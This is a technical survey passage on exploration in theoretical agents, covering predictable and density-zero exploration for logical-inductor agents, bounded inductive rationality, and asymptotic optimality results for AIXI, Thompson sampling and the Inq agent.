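Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) starts from the same limitation, that unpredictable trials show an agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski sees two problems with the obvious remedy, which is to explore in a way that others can foresee. If the agent's own market can foresee the exploration too, the market's estimates for the other actions may again be useless, as they are with the powers-of-two calendar. And in a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who foresees that the agent will cooperate can defect, so the agent learns to defect as well.

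To deal with the opponent, he proposes exploring over *policies* instead of single actions. A policy here is a rule that turns the agent's forecast of the other player into a probability of cooperating. His example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher (say 0.01) than its estimate of the other player's. Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. An opponent that cooperates with probability p then gets 2(p + 0.01) − p = p + 0.02 on average, so it gains by cooperating more, until NicerBot cooperates for certain. If the opponent can see that the agent is trying out NicerBot, it has a reason to cooperate, and the agent can learn that NicerBot is a good policy.

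Policies can also include deliberate randomness. A comment on the proposal extends Demski's argument to games in which an agent should keep its opponent guessing. In such a game, predictable trials of single actions would all go badly, so the agent would never discover that a random mixture of actions does well.

To keep exploration unpredictable to the agent's own beliefs, Demski would have the agent choose its policy using a less developed version of them. The agent runs its logical inductor for a much shorter time than it could and uses those early prices to pick a policy, with the usual ε-exploration. It then runs the inductor for the full time and feeds the later prices into the policy to get an action. The early prices can't predict the agent's own exploration, so the estimates based on them stay undistorted. Other agents that compute for longer can predict it, so the early prices come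 to reflect what happens when the agent acts predictably.

Suppose that, in Garrabrant's variant of Newcomb's problem, an early market chooses the output, but the utility still depends on the full market's price for "Aₙ = 5". If the full market has time to compute the early market's choice, that price is close to 1 when the agent explores by outputting 5 and close to 0 when it explores by outputting 10. The agent gets (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105 in the first case and (10 + 0)/1000 = 0.01 in the second. It therefore learns to output 5, whereas with ordinary exploration it would have learned to avoid 5.

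Demski calls this solution "somewhat unprincipled" and concedes several difficulties. Existing designs for logical-inductor agents would defect against NicerBot, so the agent would learn to cooperate only with more sophisticated players. But a very sophisticated player might also defect, to hold out for an even more generous policy, because it can see that its responses teach the agent which policy to use. A commenter replies that NicerBot isn't exploitable in any strong sense, since it hardly cooperates with a player that always defects.

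Early market prices also reflect less information, so an agent that decides too early lets wildly wrong prices determine its choice, while one that decides too late loses the benefit of being predictable. Demski wants the agent to decide as early as it sensibly can, but he has no definition of "sensibly". He suggests that a series of stages, each determining how the next decision is made, might help against players who hold out for better terms, though the designer would still have to choose the first stage. A market also can't evaluate every possible rule for turning later prices into actions, because there are far too many. The agent would need a short list of policies that depend on a few important beliefs, and Demski leaves open how to choose it.

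## How fast exploration may fade in a logical-induction agent

Garrabrant's agent explores at a fixed rate, so it never stops losing utility to exploration. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017) describes how the agent can explore less and less instead. With *density-zero exploration*, the agent explores infinitely often but on a share of rounds that tends to zero, so the average utility it loses per round to exploration also tends to zero.

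The post sets two requirements. An enforcing trader that keeps making a good action look bad must lose an unlimited amount of money, and the agent must not give up a significant amount of value by exploring. Suppose first that the agent decides whether to explore by tossing a coin no trader can predict. Let εₙ be the probability that it outputs the non-greedy number on round n.

### Two schedules that fade too fast

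With εₙ = 2⁻ⁿ, the exploration probabilities add up to 1, so an agent stuck on 5 will try 10 only once on average, however long it runs. In the simplified market where the enforcing trader starts with 99 dollars and the other traders with 1, it takes seven exploration rounds to make 10 the greedy action. The chance of seven ever occurring is less than one in 75 million.

With εₙ = 1/n, the exploration probabilities have an infinite sum, which is enough for a reinforcement learner with a single state and enough to ruin an enforcing trader that bets on every round. But a trader can choose to bet only on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores with probability 2⁻ᵏ on the kth of these bets, so this trader faces the first schedule again. The agent may well learn to output 10 on the other rounds, but it can go on outputting 5 forever on the powers of two.

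If every round matters equally, this hardly hurts the agent. Only 19 of the bets fall in the first million rounds, and the agent loses at most half a unit of utility on each, or 9.5 units in total. The concern in the post is that some rounds may matter more than others. Suppose the stakes on round n are n times as high as usual whenever n is a power of two. Then the twenty high-stakes rounds among the first 2²⁰ (about a million) account for two-thirds of the total stakes.

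This is why the post requires infinite exploration on every efficiently computable infinite set of rounds.

### Why an efficiently computable schedule cannot work

Garrabrant later pointed out that this requirement rules out every efficiently computable schedule that tends to zero. The proof uses the schedule to find a set of rounds on which the agent explores too little.

Let n₁ be the first round on which εₙ is below 1/2, n₂ the first later round on which it is below 1/4, n₃ the first round after that on which it is below 1/8, and so on. All these rounds exist because the schedule tends to zero. The total probability of exploring on them is less than

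1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

An efficient program can also recognise these rounds. To check whether round n is one of them, it computes ε₁, ε₂ and so on up to εₙ, and moves on to the next threshold each time the schedule drops below the current one. This takes n polynomial-time computations, so the whole check runs in polynomial time. The set of rounds is therefore infinite and efficiently computable, yet with probability one the agent explores in only finitely many of them.

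The table shows the start of this set for three schedules.

| Schedule | First five rounds in the set |
|---|---|
| 1/n | 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 |
| 1/√n | 5, 17, 65, 257, 1,025 |
| 1/ln n, from n = 3 | 8, 55, 2,981, 8,886,111, about 8 × 10¹³ |

A slower schedule makes the set sparser but can't get rid of it. If the coin tosses are independent, the probability that the agent never explores anywhere on the set is at least

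(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.289

So for any schedule of this kind, an enforcing trader that bets only on this set loses nothing in more than a quarter of runs.

The proof applies to any efficiently computable schedule whose exploration probability keeps dropping below every positive level, however briefly, even if the probability doesn't tend to zero. The schedule that explores only on rounds numbered by powers of two is an extreme case, because its exploration probability is zero on all other rounds. An efficiently computable schedule can therefore meet the requirement only if its exploration probability eventually stays above some fixed positive level, and then the share of exploration rounds doesn't tend to zero.

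A reinforcement learner with a lookup table avoids this problem because what it learns on other rounds also corrects its estimates on the sparse set.

### The same attack on the self-prediction rule

Garrabrant's own agent explores without flipping coins. It outputs 10 whenever the price of "Aₙ = 10" is below a threshold εₙ, so the sequence of thresholds is its exploration schedule. If the thresholds tend to zero and an efficient program can compute them, traders can prevent all exploration on the sparse set.

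Two traders are enough to make the agent output 5 in the five-and-ten problem. The enforcing trader holds the price of a contract on 10 near zero, as before. A second trader buys shares in "Aₙ = 10" to keep their price just above εₙ, so that the exploration rule never applies. The agent values 5 at 0.5 and 10 at almost nothing, so it outputs 5. The contracts on 10 then lapse and the enforcing trader loses nothing, but the second trader's shares become worthless.

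In the simplified market, the second trader's total loss stays small. Suppose the remaining traders have 3 dollars between them and stake it all on selling these shares. At price p, a seller risks 1 − p dollars per share, so the sellers can sell 3/(1 − p) shares. When the shares turn out to be worthless, the sellers' money grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p).

On the kth round of the sparse set, the second trader can keep p at or below 2⁻ᵏ. The sellers' money therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/0.289, or about 3.46, even over infinitely many rounds. They end up with at most $10.39, and the second trader loses at most $7.39. The enforcing trader still has $99, so the others could raise the price only to about 0.09 even if they put all their winnings into contracts on 10.

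The short-selling argument works for a fixed ε. With ε at 0.01, the sellers' money would grow by about 1 per cent every round, without limit, and the second trader would eventually go broke. The argument fails here because the thresholds on the sparse set have a finite sum. Selling one share on each of these rounds brings in less than a dollar in total, and a trader exploits the market only if its profit has no upper limit.

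### A schedule that covers every efficient set

*Density Zero Exploration* solves the problem by reserving some exploration for each efficiently computable set of rounds. It gives every such set X a positive weight p(X), and the weights sum to 1. For example, the designer could list the programs that provably run in polynomial time and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If several programs pick out the same set, that set gets their combined weight. Every efficiently computable set has a program on this list, because the designer can add a timer that stops the program after a polynomial number of steps.

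On the kth member of X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. The full schedule adds up these contributions:

εₙ = Σ p(X) Xₙ

Here Xₙ is 1/k if round n is the kth member of X, and 0 if round n is not in X.

Suppose that the set of all rounds has a weight of 1/2, the even rounds 1/4 and the rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on 1/8. Ignoring the remaining sets, the agent explores on round 1,023 with probability 0.5/1,023, or about 0.0005. Round 1,024 is also the 512th even round and the tenth power of two, so there the probability is

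0.5/1,024 + 0.25/512 + 0.125/10 ≈ 0.0135

This is about 28 times as high, so a trader that concentrates on the powers of two no longer encounters much less exploration than it would elsewhere.

The schedule satisfies the requirement because the exploration probabilities on any infinite set X sum to at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite however small p(X) is. If the agent's coin tosses are independent, it explores infinitely often on X with probability one.

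Proving that εₙ tends to zero takes slightly more work because the sum has infinitely many terms. We must show that εₙ eventually stays below any positive target, such as 0.01. Since the weights add up to 1, some finite collection of sets has total weight above 0.995. The other sets together contribute less than 0.005 on every round, because Xₙ is never more than 1.

For each set in the collection, Xₙ tends to zero, since every new member raises k by one. Because the collection is finite, Xₙ is below 0.005 for all of these sets after some round. Their weighted total is then also below 0.005, so εₙ is less than 0.01. The same argument works for any smaller target.

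### Computable, but not efficiently

No efficient program can compute this schedule, because it tends to zero yet gives every efficiently computable set enough exploration. A slower program can compute it to any desired accuracy by running the programs on the list in turn until the remaining weight is too small to matter. Each program on the list runs in polynomial time, but one may take n² steps and another n¹⁰⁰, and no single polynomial bounds all their running times.

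Limiting the computation would bring the original problem back. If the agent used only the first n programs on round n and stopped each one after n² steps, an efficient program could compute the schedule, and the proof above would produce a set that the schedule doesn't cover.

An agent that can flip coins doesn't have to compute the sum. It can pick one program at random according to the weights, check whether the current round is the kth member of that program's set, and if so explore with probability 1/k. This gives exactly the right exploration probability. But the agent may pick a very slow program, so no polynomial limits how long a round can take. An agent that relies on a logical inductor already has this kind of problem, since no efficient program can compute the inductor's prices either.

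Under this schedule, the agent may explore extremely slowly on a set X with a small weight p(X). After K members of X, the expected number of explorations due to X's own term is p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). The table shows how large K must be for this number to reach 1.

| Weight p(X) | Members of X needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 12,367 |
| 0.05 | about 272 million |
| 0.01 | about 1.5 × 10⁴³ |

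If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the seventh program already has a weight below 0.01. Other sets that overlap with X add to its exploration, but the proof doesn't depend on them, and the designer may not know how much they add.

The numbers are this large partly because the post uses the rate 1/k. Its proofs would also work with any other rate that tends to zero and has an infinite sum. At the rate 1/√k, a set with a weight of 0.01 would need only about 2,600 members for one expected exploration, but the agent would explore more overall. If the set of all rounds has a weight of 1/2, its term alone would cause about 1,000 explorations in the first million rounds, compared with about 7 at the rate 1/k.

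### Sets that depend on prices

The construction covers sets of rounds that a program can pick out without using market prices. Traders can also select rounds by price, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the weightings a program can generate from market prices form a larger class than the efficiently computable ones.

*Density Zero Exploration* doesn't cover this larger class. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* (2018) covers it, and its author "very strongly" expects the agent to explore infinitely often on every such weighting. But the post assumes an exploration schedule that falls as 1/k along the weighting where the enforcing trader bets, and it doesn't construct a single schedule that does this for all price-dependent weightings at once.

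A designer might try extending the weighted list to include programs that read the price history, but would then have to decide how to handle fuzzy sets, which have no kth member. The amount of exploration would also depend on the prices, which would themselves depend on how much exploration the traders expect. Neither post works this out.

### When results arrive late

The weighted schedule can also provide the thresholds for the self-prediction rule. Suppose an agent using these thresholds outputs 5 on every late member of X. A trader could then sell shares in "Aₙ = 10" on those rounds, receiving at least p(X)/k for the kth one, and every share would be worthless. These payments sum to infinity, so the trader seems able to exploit the market, which would prove that the agent can't stop exploring on X.

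*A difficulty with density zero exploration* points out a gap in this argument. The trader may have to wait a long time to find out whether the agent explored. Suppose, for example, that a share sold on the kth member of X settles only when the 2kth member arrives. The trader then has two options:

- It can sell a share on every member of X. By the time it reaches member 2K, about K of its shares are still unsettled, and each of them could cost it up to a dollar. Its possible losses therefore grow without limit.
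- It can wait for each share to settle before selling the next. It then sells on members 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the guaranteed payments add up to only p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2p(X). With a weight of 0.01, that is two cents over the whole infinite sequence.

Neither option exploits the market, although the second would if ε were fixed. An agent that explores by tossing coins avoids this problem because its exploration doesn't depend on what traders can earn.

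The author later withdrew the objection in a comment, calling it "not that relevant". The correction relies on the patient trader's rounds forming a set of their own, B. If an efficient program can pick out B, then B has its own weight and its own count in the schedule. On the jth member of B, the threshold is at least p(B)/j, even though the contribution from X has shrunk to p(X)/2ʲ⁻¹. The patient trader therefore receives at least p(B) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without bound, and never has more than one unsettled share. So the agent must explore infinitely often on B, and therefore also on X, which contains B.

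An efficient program can pick out B only if the delay is suitably limited. The comment assumes that the trader learns what happened on round n within f(n) days, for some function f such that f(n) can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues call such functions *deferral functions* and use them in their theorem on unbiasedness from feedback.

This assumption is mild if the agent is a computer program. Let f(n) be the number of steps it takes to simulate the deductive process until it settles what the agent did on round n. Computing f(n) then takes about f(n) steps, and the real deductive process settles the question by day f(n), provided that simulating a day takes at least one step. The trader can therefore find a sparse enough set however long the delays are. But longer delays make B sparser, and the exploration that the proof guarantees comes later.

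### Why estimates get worse as actions get rarer

An agent's estimates can be poor even if every enforcing trader goes bankrupt. Each conditional estimate is a ratio of two prices. As exploration fades, both prices shrink for any non-greedy action, so small errors in them change the ratio more.

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, analysed this effect for another model of reasoning with limited computing time. In one of the paper's examples, someone who can't factorise 7,614,829 mentally can still check for small factors and estimate a probability of about 22 per cent that it is prime. (It is 271 × 28,099.) An *optimal polynomial-time estimator* is a polynomial-time algorithm that makes such estimates with an average squared error at most negligibly larger than that of any other polynomial-time algorithm.

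Kosoy's theorem on conditional estimates uses a closely related definition. When the estimator's error in each case is multiplied by any bounded quantity that an efficient algorithm can compute, the products must have a negligible average. This means no efficient algorithm can find a pattern in the errors.

To apply this to actions, let L be 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be its utility, between 0 and 1. Suppose that a is an optimal estimate of L and b is an optimal estimate of L × U. The conditional estimate of the utility is then c = b/a. Since b = ac, its error satisfies

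L(c − U) = (b − LU) − c(a − L)

The right-hand side contains only the errors of the two unconditional estimates, and the second is multiplied by c, which an efficient algorithm can compute. Both terms therefore have a negligible average. (Kosoy cuts c off at the limits of the possible utilities and proves that this makes only a negligible difference.)

The left-hand side is zero whenever the agent doesn't take the action. So if the agent takes the action in a fraction q of all cases, and the right-hand side averages δ, the average error in the cases where it takes the action can be as large as δ/q. If δ is 0.001, this limit is 0.002 for an action the agent takes half the time and 0.1 for one it takes 1 per cent of the time. For an action it takes 0.1 per cent of the time, the limit is 1, which is the whole range of possible utilities, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

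Kosoy also proves a converse, which helps explain how such errors can persist. Multiplying the conditional estimate by *a* gives an optimal estimate of L × U, even if the error allowed in the conditional estimate is 1/q times as large. A reasoner can therefore be very good at predicting how often it will take an action and do well, but still be bad at predicting how well it would do if it took the action.

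*Musings on Exploration*, another post from 2018, cites Kosoy's theorem as a reason to expect worse estimates for unlikely actions. The theorem only gives an upper limit on the error, so a particular estimate may be much better than this limit. The theorem isn't about logical inductors, but their estimates involve the same division by a small number. On the thousandth member of a set with a weight of 0.01, that set's term in the schedule is 0.00001. If the agent explores no more than this, the errors in the two prices must be much smaller than 0.00001 for their ratio to be reliable.

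Garrabrant and colleagues prove that pricing errors tend to zero, but not that they shrink faster than exploration fades under a given schedule. *Density Zero Exploration* argues that a trader that keeps betting against a good action on every round of an efficiently computable set will run out of money, but it doesn't prove that the conditional estimates converge to the true values.

### Actions with lasting effects

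The argument that an agent loses nothing in the limit from fading exploration assumes that actions have only short-term effects. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges that if some action would destroy all value forever, the agent must never take it, which conflicts with exploring infinitely often. *Musings on Exploration* objects to exploration steps mainly for this reason, since an agent that keeps exploring in a world with irreversible traps is certain to fall into one. Its examples include launching a nuclear arsenal and overwriting the agent's source code with random bits. The post proposes instead that the agent explore only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring, and ask a human when it suspects a trap. It also notes that the usual logical-inductor setting can't represent traps, because it scores each round separately. A commenter replies that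 whether something is a trap depends on how uncertainty is divided into hypotheses. If action A leads to heaven with probability 70 per cent and otherwise to hell, and action B gives even odds, A is the better choice, but it becomes a possible trap if each outcome is treated as a separate hypothesis about the world. Another reply suggests that these agents learn mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, so few of them would explore disastrously. The post's author answers that the standard agent would still explore infinitely often itself. The author also expects an agent to remove its exploration step as it becomes more capable, but a further reply argues that it would keep the step if exploration is useful and the agent can recognise this.

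## Infinite testing of hypotheses and policies

An agent can also explore by trying out whole decision rules instead of single actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that does this over a sequence of decisions. Each decision has finitely many options, and the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the option it takes. The theory doesn't define the rewards the other options would have given.

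On each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will receive. A *hypothesis* is a rule that does the same: it recommends an option and promises a reward. One hypothesis might be "output 10 and expect 1", and another might recommend different options on even and odd rounds. An agent is *boundedly rational* in this theory if it meets two conditions:

- *No overestimation*: in the long run, the agent's average estimate doesn't exceed its average reward.
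- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent's tests must show that it promises too much.

A test of a hypothesis is a round on which the agent takes the option the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's *record* is the total reward on its tests minus the total it promised on them. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many rounds, coverage requires its record to tend to minus infinity along those rounds. Each test can lower the record by at most 1, so the agent must test the hypothesis infinitely often.

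An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, so avoiding overestimation doesn't guarantee good choices. Coverage forces an agent's estimates up to the level of any promise that holds, and the condition against overestimating then forces its rewards up to the level of its estimates.

### An auction between 5 and 10

The agent Oesterheld and colleagues describe holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis starts with no money and bids the reward it promises or its wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n.

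In Garrabrant's version of the choice between 5 and 10, outputting 5 gives 0.5 and outputting 10 gives 1. Suppose the first hypothesis is "output 5 and expect 0.5" and the second is "output 10 and expect 1".

| Round | Bid for 5 | Bid for 10 | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 (by a tie-break) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.458 | 5 | 0.5 |
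| 5 | 0.5 | 0.521 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

By round 5, the second hypothesis has accumulated enough allowance to win. It pays 0.521, receives 1, and can bid its full promise from then on.

A wealthy pessimist can't prevent this the way the enforcing trader could in a logical inductor, because nobody in the auction can bet against 10. A hypothesis can only keep the agent away from 10 by winning the auction with a bid on 5, and it loses money every time it wins with a bid above 0.5.

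The agent therefore needs no belief about what would happen if it output 10. The only value given for 10 is a hypothesis's promise, which the agent tests by outputting 10. The agent also doesn't have to keep trying 5, because once its estimate is 1, no hypothesis can promise more and coverage requires no further tests. Coverage is thus a weaker requirement than GLIE, which requires the agent to keep trying even actions it already knows to be poor.

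The general theorem applies when efficient programs can identify a sequence of options and compute a reward Lₙ such that each option guarantees at least Lₙ if the agent takes it. In the limit, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of Lₙ. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends these options and promises Lₙ. Its record can never be negative, so the agent's estimate can fall below Lₙ only finitely often.

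Promises also correct for the choice of test rounds. Suppose that each option is a number and its reward is that number. One rule picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above one half. If the agent tested the first rule mainly when all the numbers were small, the second would have a higher average reward. But if the first rule promises exactly the number it picks, its record stays at zero whichever rounds the agent tests it on.

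### How rare tests may become

Hypotheses pay for their tests from their allowance. They can't go into debt, so the winners' total overpayment can't exceed the total allowance. With an allowance of 1/(n × i²), the overpayment is at most 23.7 over the first million rounds, or an average of 0.000024 per round.

The allowance also ensures that the agent keeps testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate. If such a hypothesis stopped winning auctions, its savings would eventually exceed 1, and it could bid its full promise. The agent's estimate is the winning bid, so it would then be at least as high as the promise, which is a contradiction. The hypothesis must therefore win infinitely often. Its allowance adds up to infinity, yet it has less than 1 left whenever the agent still rejects it, so its total losses on tests must grow without bound.

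These tests can be extremely rare. Suppose the best honest bid is 0.5 and some hypothesis always promises 1 but earns nothing. If it is first on the list, it is tested at most 28 times in a million rounds. If it is tenth, its first test comes after about 3 × 10²¹ rounds, and each later test takes about 5 × 10²¹ times as many rounds as the one before.

The designer can choose other allowances, as long as each hypothesis receives an infinite total and the average amount paid out per round tends to zero. With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), the tenth hypothesis gets its first test after about 660 rounds, but the upper bound on average overestimation over a million rounds rises to 0.0033. Density-zero exploration involves the same trade-off.

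Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent exists for any set of hypotheses that a program can list. If each hypothesis takes at most some constant multiple of g(n) steps on round n, the agent needs on the order of g(n) × q(n) steps, where q can grow as slowly as the designer likes, provided a program can compute it quickly. The agent stays within this bound by considering only finitely many hypotheses at a time and gradually adding more.

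The agent needs the extra factor if, on infinitely many rounds, it faces a real choice and estimates less than 1. If the agent ran within the same limit as the hypotheses, one of them could simulate it, recommend an option the agent would not take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then reject this hypothesis infinitely often and never test it.

### Unpredictable payoffs and other players

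Suppose the agent can either take a known payment or bet on a binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. On round n the bet is on digit number 2ⁿ, which is presumably too hard to compute in time. If the known payment alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent should bet when it is 0.4 and take the payment when it is 0.6, for an average of 0.55 per round.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agent learns to do at least this well if the digits are random enough. More precisely, an option's payoffs must average the expected amount on every infinite set of rounds that a program with the agent's own computing time can pick out. (Their definition leaves out the division that turns a sum into an average, but the proof includes it.)

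The payoffs have to look random to the agent because its algorithm chooses the test rounds. If a bet happened to fail on exactly those rounds, the agent would reject it even if it paid well on average. The theorem therefore needs payoffs that can't be predicted from the agent's choice of test rounds, whereas Garrabrant's agent needed exploration that traders couldn't predict.

Predictable tests can even help when the environment responds to the agent. In one version of Newcomb's problem, option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes option 1, and option 2 always pays p/4 more. Always taking option 1 earns 0.75, while always taking option 2 earns 0.25. Every test of the hypothesis "take option 1 and expect 0.75" pays 0.75 if the predictor foresees the tests too. The agent therefore learns to take option 1, whereas the greedy learners that Bell and colleagues studied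 settled on the worse policy in their version.

Oesterheld and colleagues use this example to argue against *regret*, a common standard in learning theory that compares the agent's reward with what the best option would have given. Always taking option 2 gives zero regret but the lowest reward. They also object to requiring that an agent randomise, although they concede that artificial agents can almost always do so in practice.

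Their result on games allows a wider range of outcomes. In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 0.7 if they cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting, and two boundedly rational agents will each average at least that in the limit. But for any pattern of play that gives both players more than 0.3, some pair of these agents settles arbitrarily close to it, including a pair that cooperates almost all the time.

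Suppose that both players always estimate 0.5, cooperate on 95 per cent of rounds and reserve the rest for tests. Whenever one player tests a hypothesis that predicts a reward above 0.5, the other defects. The test then yields at most 0.3, so even the hypothesis "defect and expect 1" builds up a poor record, although defecting on an ordinary round would have yielded 1. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that independently designed agents would end up as such a pair. It also shows that infinitely many tests needn't be representative of ordinary rounds.

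The theory asks the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it doesn't cover actions that pay off later.

### When the environment can be any computable process

General reinforcement learning accounts for later rewards. The environment can be any process that a program can simulate, including one that never returns to an earlier state. An agent can't try every action infinitely often in a situation that occurs only once, so the theory instead sets a standard for the agent's expected future rewards.

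Let V\* be the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could obtain from the present history onwards, and let V be what the agent's own policy will obtain. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards:

- *Strong asymptotic optimality*: the gap V\* − V tends to zero.
- *Weak asymptotic optimality*: the average of the gap over the first n rounds tends to zero.

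An agent that deliberately takes a bad action on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on may meet the weak standard but not the strong one. The more familiar standard of Pareto optimality would be useless here, since every policy meets it, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

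Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't achieve even weak optimality. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gives every computable environment a prior probability, updates on its experience and takes the action with the highest expected value. In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly optimal by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a badly chosen prior can prevent AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour, and that adding exploration can help.

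Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 0.5, "down" gives none and γ = 0.9. Choosing "down" three times in a row lowers the agent's value from 0.5 to at most about 0.36, so a strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often. A second environment is identical except that, after the last such run, three consecutive choices of "down" unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent sees the same rewards in both environments, so it makes the same choices and never finds the larger reward, although looking for it would be worth about 0.73.

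They also prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. An environment can run the policy's program, predict its next action and reward only a different one. This resembles the limit on boundedly rational agents, but a small increase in computing time does not avoid it, because the environments include every computable one.

Exploration can also take up too much of a far-sighted agent's life for any deterministic policy to be weakly optimal. This happens when the discount weight on round k is 1/(k(k + 1)). An agent of age n then always places half its weight on rewards after round 2n, so it may have to explore for as long as it has already lived to find a better reward. Repeated exploration of this length would take up a fixed share of its life.

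### Exploring in bursts

With ordinary discounting by a constant γ, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal with probability one. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its experience. On round n, it also starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/n, acting at random for log n rounds.

The probabilities 1/n sum to infinity, so bursts never stop. In the first million rounds, the policy starts about 14 bursts and, with natural logarithms, spends roughly 100 rounds exploring. The share of rounds spent exploring tends to zero.

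The bursts let an agent find a reward that requires several correct choices in a row, which it might never find by exploring independently on each round with probability 1/n. In a long enough burst, random actions make ten correct choices between two options with probability 1/1,024, however late the burst begins. Because log n grows without limit, the bursts eventually become long enough for any fixed number of choices.

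In the proof, the agent rules out environments on its list that contradict its experience but never rules out the true one, so it eventually settles on some environment. If that environment led to a lasting average loss, the loss would be substantial on so many rounds that the 1/n probabilities of starting a burst on them would add up to infinity. Infinitely many bursts would therefore begin on such rounds. With probability one, the agent would eventually act optimally for the true environment throughout one of these bursts and see something impossible in its chosen environment.

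This argument doesn't rule out errors on rounds as sparse as the powers of two, but weak optimality permits them because they don't affect the average. The requirement is stricter for a logical-induction agent that has to explore on every efficiently computable set of rounds.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* explores without a separate schedule. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent follows each policy for an *effective horizon*, a period long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future.

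The expected gap V\* − V provably tends to zero. The theorem covers both random and deterministic environments and requires only that the agent's countable list of environments include the true one, with positive prior probability. As the agent's beliefs settle, a policy that is optimal for a randomly drawn environment becomes very likely to be nearly optimal for the true one.

An example from their paper shows how Thompson sampling differs from ordinary Bayesian planning. Suppose arm 1 of a slot machine always pays 0.99, and exactly one of 100 other arms pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. With γ = 0.9, a Bayesian planner never leaves arm 1, because the reward it would lose by searching outweighs the extra 0.01 per round it could gain. Thompson sampling always acts as if it knew which arm wins, so it tries about 50 arms on average before finding the right one. From then on, it earns 0.01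 more per round than the Bayesian planner.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues consider a list of environments in which a better path opens after round 1, after round 2 and so on, and one in which it never opens. If it never opens, the agent can rule out only the opening times it has already checked, so it keeps going back to check. Each time it starts down the path, it must waste another step, which leaves its value at least 0.045 below optimal when γ = 0.9. The agent does this infinitely often, although the probability that it does so in any given round tends to zero.

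They leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. A small expected gap on late rounds doesn't guarantee that the average gap converges in every typical run.

### Exploring while there is something to learn

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows that a randomised agent can meet the strong standard. The agent, Inq, considers *expeditions*, plans chosen to yield as much information as possible over a fixed number of rounds. Inq follows the current step of an m-round expedition with probability proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, up to a maximum probability of 1/(m²(m + 1)).

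Inq decides again every round whether to continue, so each attempt at a ten-round expedition has at most about a 4 × 10⁻³¹ chance of being completed. This is very inefficient, but it avoids the commitment that prevents Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal. Even mid-expedition, Inq will probably go back to maximising reward, so its value doesn't drop sharply.

The proof requires a prior with finite entropy, so Inq can expect to gain only a finite amount of information. If it kept following some expedition with a probability above a fixed level, it would expect to gain an infinite amount. Its exploration probability must therefore tend to zero, and so must the expected information gain on which that probability depends. Inq's predictions then become accurate for every course of action over any fixed number of rounds, including those it rarely follows, so maximising expected reward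 brings it close to the optimal value.

Unlike a GLIE schedule of c/n, Inq's exploration has no fixed minimum. Inq can neglect an action whose consequences it already knows, but not one it still expects to learn from. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't become ever more far-sighted, and they suspect, but haven't proved, that strong optimality is impossible without this assumption. No program can compute Inq for the full class of environments.

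They also tested an approximate version of Inq in simulated grids where one cell gave a reward with probability 0.75. Averaged over 50 runs, Inq performed about as well as Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid and better on a 20 × 20 grid. BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with separate phases of exploration, did about as well as Inq on both. An agent in grids like these benefits simply from visiting new cells, so the experiments don't test the theorem's wider claim. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) draws on this literature, including the work on Thompson sampling and Inq.

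None of these agents needs a communicating environment, because V\* is the best value still available from the agent's current position. If an agent's first action leaves it unable to earn any further reward, it is strongly optimal from then on. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might hide a large reward.

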